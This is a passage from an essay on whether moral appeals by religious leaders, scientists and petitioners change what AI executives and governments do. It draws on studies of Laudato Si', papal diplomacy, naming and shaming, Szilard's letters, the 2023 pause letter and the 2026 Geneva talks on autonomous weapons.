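Keane's objection is most damaging to Altman's average. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to eat meat. A Jain would say never, many Muslims would say yes if it is halal, and a cattle farmer in Texas might see no moral question. Advice to eat somewhat less meat would be a kind of average, but it would express none of their views. The objection applies less to Anthropic's stated interest in how character forms, because the company can learn something about that from traditions that disagree on rules. But the company still decides whom to invite and what to learn from them, and it has not published a list of the traditions it consulted.

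These meetings also gave faith leaders a say mainly in how a model should behave. A company could take excellent advice on that while ignoring everyone on whether to build the next model. Religious advisers who want to keep their standing to criticise should probably refuse payment, avoid confidentiality agreements, and tell the company at the start that they may object in public.

### Speaking for an audience

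Anyone who admonishes a famous executive in public may also want to look good. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke's "Moral Grandstanding" (2016) defines a grandstander as someone who contributes to a public moral discussion largely to convince others that he is morally respectable. They describe several resulting habits, including piling on, when people add their voices to a criticism that others have already made, and ramping up, when each speaker makes a stronger claim than the last. For example, one critic might call a model's release careless, the next reckless, and a third criminal. Tosi and Warmke's main worry was that listeners become cynical and stop taking moral talk seriously, which would be especially bad if the warnings about AI were true.

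Some people who sign a statement with a thousand signatures may be piling on, but a petition may also seek many signatures to show a leader how many people share a concern. Tosi and Warmke themselves advise against accusing people of grandstanding, because we rarely know enough about anyone's motives. The accusation can also be a way of changing the subject, and critics can make it just as easily against an executive who publishes a long essay about his own caution.

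A speaker's motive matters when we have to take his word for something, such as what happened inside a laboratory, but much less when he gives reasons that others can check. Even if a bishop asks for a model's test results because he wants publicity, the public still needs them.

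## Whether moral appeals change what leaders do

A bishop may have every right to appeal to Amodei's conscience and still not change what he does. Some people who want restraint think that leaders respond only to money, votes and force, and that moral appeals delay the work of organising against them. The best-known defender of this objection was Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant pastor who spent thirteen years at a church in Detroit, where he saw how Henry Ford treated his workers. He published *Moral Man and Immoral Society* in 1932.

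Niebuhr thought that individuals could sometimes put other people's interests ahead of their own, but that groups hardly ever could. *Reinhold Niebuhr's Ethical Dualism*, a paper Martin Luther King Jr. wrote as a graduate student, quotes the central passage, in which Niebuhr writes that every human group has "less reason to guide and to check impulse" than its members have in their personal lives. Loyalty makes this worse, because people who sacrifice themselves for a group feel unselfish while the group takes what it can. Niebuhr's main example was patriotism, but an engineer who works eighty-hour weeks for a company's mission might be in the same position. He concluded that power would mostly settle relations between groups, and he scorned preachers and teachers who expected goodwill to do it.

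If he was right, a letter may move Amodei personally without changing what he does as the head of a company with investors and rivals. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, but they have measured how appeals affect the public far more often than how they affect the person addressed.

### Pope Francis and the climate

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical that presented action on climate change as a moral duty. Several teams surveyed Americans before and after its release, so it is probably the most closely studied recent religious appeal.

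Edward Maibach and colleagues had the most encouraging results. For George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *The Francis Effect* (2015), they surveyed the same people (905, according to Commonweal) in spring and again in October. Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015) reports that the share of Catholics who were certain that the planet was warming rose from 31% to 44%. About a third of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views, most of them only a little. Everyone in the country could hear about the encyclical, so the researchers had no group that hadn't been exposed to it and couldn't separate its effect from that of other events that summer. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* also credits severe droughts with convincing Americans that the climate was changing.

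Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) found signs of a backlash to Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*. They interviewed 2,755 people by phone, about half just before the encyclical came out and half in the two weeks after. Liberals who had heard of it were more worried about climate change than liberals who had not, but conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also rated the pope as less credible on the subject.

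These differences were small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to hear the news. To check, Li and colleagues looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the encyclical. The 175 who first heard of it between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised. Asheley Landrum and colleagues studied the same 602 people. They found no direct effect on beliefs about how serious climate change was, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*. The pope gained credibility, mostly among liberals, which Landrum summarised by saying he had "excited his base". People who found him more credible were more concerned about climate change.

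An experiment with 1,212 American adults makes a general conservative backlash look less likely. Researchers briefly reminded some participants of Francis before asking about climate change, and those participants, particularly Republicans, were more likely to call it a moral issue. They answered moments after the reminder, so the effect may not have lasted. But outside the experiment, conservatives had heard about the encyclical together with the replies to it. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for president, said he didn't get his economic policy from the pope, and Republicans may have been reacting to him as much as to Francis.

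Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, reanalyzed Maibach's survey and found that support for climate action rose more among Catholics who attended church every week than among other people. Some of these Catholics had become surer that the planet was warming, and some had come to see warming as a religious issue, but only the first change was associated with more support for action. Some of these results are statistically weak, and the method can't rule out that wanting action made people readier to accept the facts. Still, the findings suggest that a bishop might do more good by telling his congregation that Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10% than by calling recklessness a sin.

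*Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues, 2017) also used Maibach's survey, this time to examine what people did afterwards. Among people who were already worried, those who had heard more from the pope became more likely to reward companies for their climate policies and more willing to join a campaign. There was no clear increase in contacting officials, which is harder and much rarer. People reported their own exposure and actions, and some may have exaggerated both.

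None of this research measured what politicians did. Francis appealed to Donald Trump in person when Trump visited the Vatican on 24 May 2017. He gave Trump a copy of *Laudato Si'*, which Trump promised to read. Eight days later, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Leo has had no more success with Trump on AI. Four months after *Magnifica Humanitas*, Trump told the United Nations that he planned to encourage the technology, "not rein it in" (Christian 2026, in *Experts*).

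### What papal visits change

In October 1991 John Paul II toured Brazil, and his speeches touched on contraception and the family. Interviewers for a health survey happened to be working in the north-east of the country before, during and after the visit, so Rasul and Bassi, in *Persuasion*, could compare people who answered before the pope arrived with similar people who answered afterwards. Intentions to use contraception fell by more than 40%. Births rose by about 1.6% nine months later, but over the following years women had children sooner rather than having more. The American Economic Association concludes in its summary that the pope's message had no real lasting influence.

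A bishop who hopes to change public opinion about AI should probably expect something similar. If he is lucky, people will listen for a few months, which could be useful if Congress votes on a bill in that time.

Marek Endrich and Jerg Gutmann reported in 2020 that countries' human rights records tended to improve around papal visits. A dictator who expects international press coverage has an obvious reason to free a few prisoners. But popes choose where they go and may prefer countries where human rights are already improving, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the visits caused.

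### Shaming governments

Political scientists have a larger body of evidence on naming and shaming, in which outsiders publicly criticise a government for abusing people. In "Sticks and Stones" (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton tracked criticism of 145 countries by the United Nations, Amnesty International and the news media from 1975 to 2000. Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections. They seldom reduced killing and torture, and some did more of both. She suggested that some leaders could not control their police, while others used terror to cancel out the reforms they had just made.

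An AI company could respond to a moral appeal by publishing a new safety framework while still training its next model on the old schedule. That is a good reason to ask for changes that outsiders can check.

Matthew Krain's "J'accuse!" (2012) reports a more hopeful result for the worst crimes. He studied genocides and other mass political killings under way between 1976 and 2008, and found that the killing tended to become less severe after criticism by Amnesty, the Western press or the UN's human rights commission. This can be partly reconciled with Hafner-Burton's result because Krain started from extreme cases, where killers could escape a lot of attention by killing less and violence had more room to fall. Starting there also weakens his study, since extreme violence often subsides anyway. Hafner-Burton's study has the reverse problem, because critics tend to speak up when a government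 is getting worse, and some of the violence that followed their criticism would have happened without it.

Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of criticism depends on who makes it. Much of her evidence comes from a UN procedure in which countries review one another's human rights records and the country under review says which recommendations it accepts. Governments criticise their friends less often and more gently than their rivals, but are more likely to accept what a friend recommends. A rival's criticism can even help a leader, who can tell the public that foreigners are attacking the nation. Accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, so her data are better evidence of what governments will agree to than of how they treat people. Her account still fits the AI race. Xi Jinping could dismiss a demand to slow down much more easily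 if it came from Washington than from Brazil, and Sam Altman has more reason to listen to Microsoft than to Elon Musk.

### Companies and their executives

Companies sometimes give in to public pressure. Myers and colleagues cite research showing that consumer boycotts with at least some national press coverage change a company's practices about a quarter of the time, and about half the time if they include protests. Newspapers are more likely to cover the strongest campaigns, so the average boycott probably succeeds less often.

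Matthew Johnson found a much cleaner test in "Regulation by Shame" (2020). From 2009, the American workplace safety regulator issued a press release whenever it fined an employer more than a set amount, usually $40,000. Employers fined just above that amount were much like those fined just below it, except for the publicity. Johnson compared what happened at other nearby workplaces in the same industry, and found that inspectors recorded 73% fewer violations there after a press release. He calculated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections for the same effect. The employers seem to have worried mainly about how their workers would react.

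Shaming has had less effect on executives' own pay. John Core, Wayne Guay and David Larcker collected more than 11,000 press articles about chief executives' pay from 1994 to 2002. Reporters were fairly good at identifying executives who earned more than their companies' size and results could explain. But the researchers found little evidence that boards responded by cutting the excess or replacing the chief executive. Boards could ignore bad press if customers and staff did not act on it.

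The closest thing to an experiment on appeals to named individuals involved American state legislators. Before the 2012 elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler randomly divided 1,169 of them into groups and sent one group letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election if they said false things. Those legislators were less likely than the others to have their accuracy publicly questioned, though this was rare in every group. The letters cost almost nothing and seem to have worked, but they appealed to the legislators' interests. The experiment did not test a letter that simply asked them to be honest.

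These results mostly support Niebuhr. Publicity changed behaviour when somebody could punish the target for ignoring it. But nobody has run a controlled test of appeals to conscience on the leaders of large organisations, so the best evidence about such appeals comes from history.

### Szilard's two letters

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Szilard sent it through official channels, but General Groves, the project's head, held it until 1 August, when Truman was still in Europe. Truman almost certainly never saw it, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

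We therefore cannot tell from the petition whether a moral appeal would have moved Truman. The petition probably would not have changed much, because the military had already issued the order to bomb on 25 July, and Truman could have thought that the surrender terms the Allies published the next day met part of the scientists' request.

Szilard had more success with an earlier appeal. In August 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He gave it to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt and read the case to him in person that October. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it started with only $6,000, and the government committed itself to building a bomb only after British scientists reported in 1941 that one was feasible. Unlike the petition, the 1939 letter reached Roosevelt in time, came through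 someone he trusted, and asked for something that served his country's interests.

After the war Szilard and many other scientists, having failed to get a petition to the president, turned to Congress. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the army a large role in controlling atomic energy, and they helped write the 1946 law that put a civilian commission in charge instead.

### Two popes and two near-wars

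Nikita Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins in December 1962 that he had been grateful for Pope John XXIII's broadcast during the Cuban missile crisis. But Khrushchev had ordered ships carrying weapons to turn back before the pope spoke on 25 October, and that same day he told his colleagues he was willing to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The final deal also included a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev wanted to end the crisis because he feared a nuclear war, and he would very likely have accepted a deal without the pope's broadcast, which at most helped him present a retreat as statesmanship.

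Cousins also carried a smaller request from the Vatican to release Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian archbishop whom the Soviets had imprisoned in 1945. Khrushchev freed him in early 1963. He gave up little by doing so, and he wanted better relations with the church.

John Paul II has a stronger claim to have stopped a war. In 1977 an arbitration court awarded Chile three small islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina's military rulers rejected the decision and in December 1978 ordered an invasion. The pope wrote to both presidents and then offered to send an envoy. Argentina called off the attack at the last moment. The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, arrived within days, and on 8 January 1979 both governments promised in writing not to use force.

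Bad weather had also delayed the Argentine fleet, and the United States was pressing the generals to stop. But the invasion was hours away, and neither country would have accepted the other's terms. Both were mostly Catholic and could give way to a pope without seeming to give way to each other. The pope's appeal did not make them agree about the islands, but it allowed six years for politics to change. Argentina's generals never accepted the settlement that John Paul proposed in 1980. They lost power after losing the Falklands War, and an elected government signed a treaty in 1984, after about four-fifths of voters had approved it.

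### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who had founded xAI the month the letter was published. No major laboratory announced a pause.

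Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI, the leading company, was therefore already doing part of what the letter asked, for its own reasons. This makes it hard to call the letter either a success or a failure, because a formal promise from OpenAI might have changed little.

The signers also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no government did. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, and 28 countries signed its declaration. Some kind of summit would probably have happened without the letter, since ChatGPT had already alarmed many ministers and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak about the danger, though some campaigners credit the letter. The letter may have made it more respectable to talk about slowing down. Amodei later came to support a slower pace,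 but he didn't cite any appeal as a reason.

### One word in Geneva

On 30 October 2026 Leo XIV asked governments to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" when they met in Geneva the next month, according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). The meeting was a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. He did not single out the states that opposed a ban.

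Many of them already agreed with Leo. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the head of the Red Cross had made a joint appeal in August. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that 50 states had called for negotiations on 22 October, eight days before Leo spoke. Most of the seven countries that put forward the main proposal are historically Catholic, including Brazil, Ireland and Mexico. As with Francis and the climate, the pope's appeal was best received by people who already agreed with it.

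The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by an employee of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, delegates were looking at a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

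Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a "significant step forward", because the need for consensus made anything stronger impossible. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to keep talking, "for the 14th year".

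There is no evidence that Leo changed any government's position, and the outcome would probably have been the same if he had said nothing. But this is a weak test of his influence, because he could have persuaded 127 countries and still lost. When a few powers can veto a decision, as in Geneva, most of the people who hear a general appeal cannot grant it. Leo could have written to Vladimir Putin and Trump and asked each to accept the word "negotiate". Both wanted to develop these weapons without restrictions, so they would most likely have refused, but each would have had to explain why he would not even begin negotiations.

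Supporters of a ban can also negotiate a separate treaty. In 1996 the same convention produced weak rules on landmines. Canada then invited willing countries to write their own treaty, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty like this can still protect many people from landmines, because dozens of countries used or made them. A similar treaty on frontier AI would do much less, since almost all the leading companies are in two countries.

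Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* reports that Leo met Nobel peace laureates on 2 December and encouraged them to keep working so that AI might become "an instrument of peace". The laureates have no veto in Geneva either, but some of them know how to campaign.

### What Niebuhr left room for

Niebuhr thought people should keep making moral arguments but combine them with pressure, and in 1932 he suggested that Black Americans could boycott businesses that discriminated. King cited him in the "Letter from Birmingham Jail" and followed something close to his advice. While King addressed the clergy by name, Black shoppers stayed away from Birmingham's downtown stores. In May 1963 the merchants agreed to desegregate their lunch counters and fitting rooms. In June President Kennedy told the country that it faced "a moral issue" and proposed the bill that became the Civil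 Rights Act of 1964.

Many Southern merchants feared that if they were the first to serve Black customers, they would lose white customers to competitors who did not. The Act removed that fear by requiring all of them to serve Black customers, so a merchant who privately disliked segregation could act on that view. Niebuhr was right that the merchants needed more than moral appeals. But without the moral argument, it is hard to see why Congress would have passed the law, or why so many people would have risked jail to demand it.

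The heads of the AI companies describe a similar fear. If they really would prefer to slow down together, as most of them say, their position is somewhat like Argentina's and Chile's in 1978. Someone they all respect could help by asking them all at once, so that each could agree without appearing to yield to a rival. The appeal would work less well on someone who wants to win the race, as Bessent seems to. Such a person would need a reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

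The size of the request also matters. Khrushchev freed an archbishop at a pope's request, but he would not remove his missiles without a promise from Kennedy. A chief executive might likewise publish a test result because a bishop asked, or say in an interview that he would support a conditional pause, as Hassabis did some months after the hunger strikes. A moral appeal alone is very unlikely to persuade a chief executive to give up a year of revenue.

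Moral appeals can also reach people who have power over the leader. OpenAI's employees, who once got Altman his job back by threatening to leave, could make a similar threat over safety. An appeal that failed to move Altman might persuade two hundred of his engineers, whom he could not replace quickly. Niebuhr would have recognised their threat as a use of power, even though conscience motivated it.

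Legislators can go further because they can bind every American company at once. A bishop could ask Amodei, Altman and Hassabis to testify on the same day in favor of a bill requiring independent tests before release. All three have called for outside testing of some kind, and testifying together would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. The bishop would still need voters' support to get the bill through Congress.
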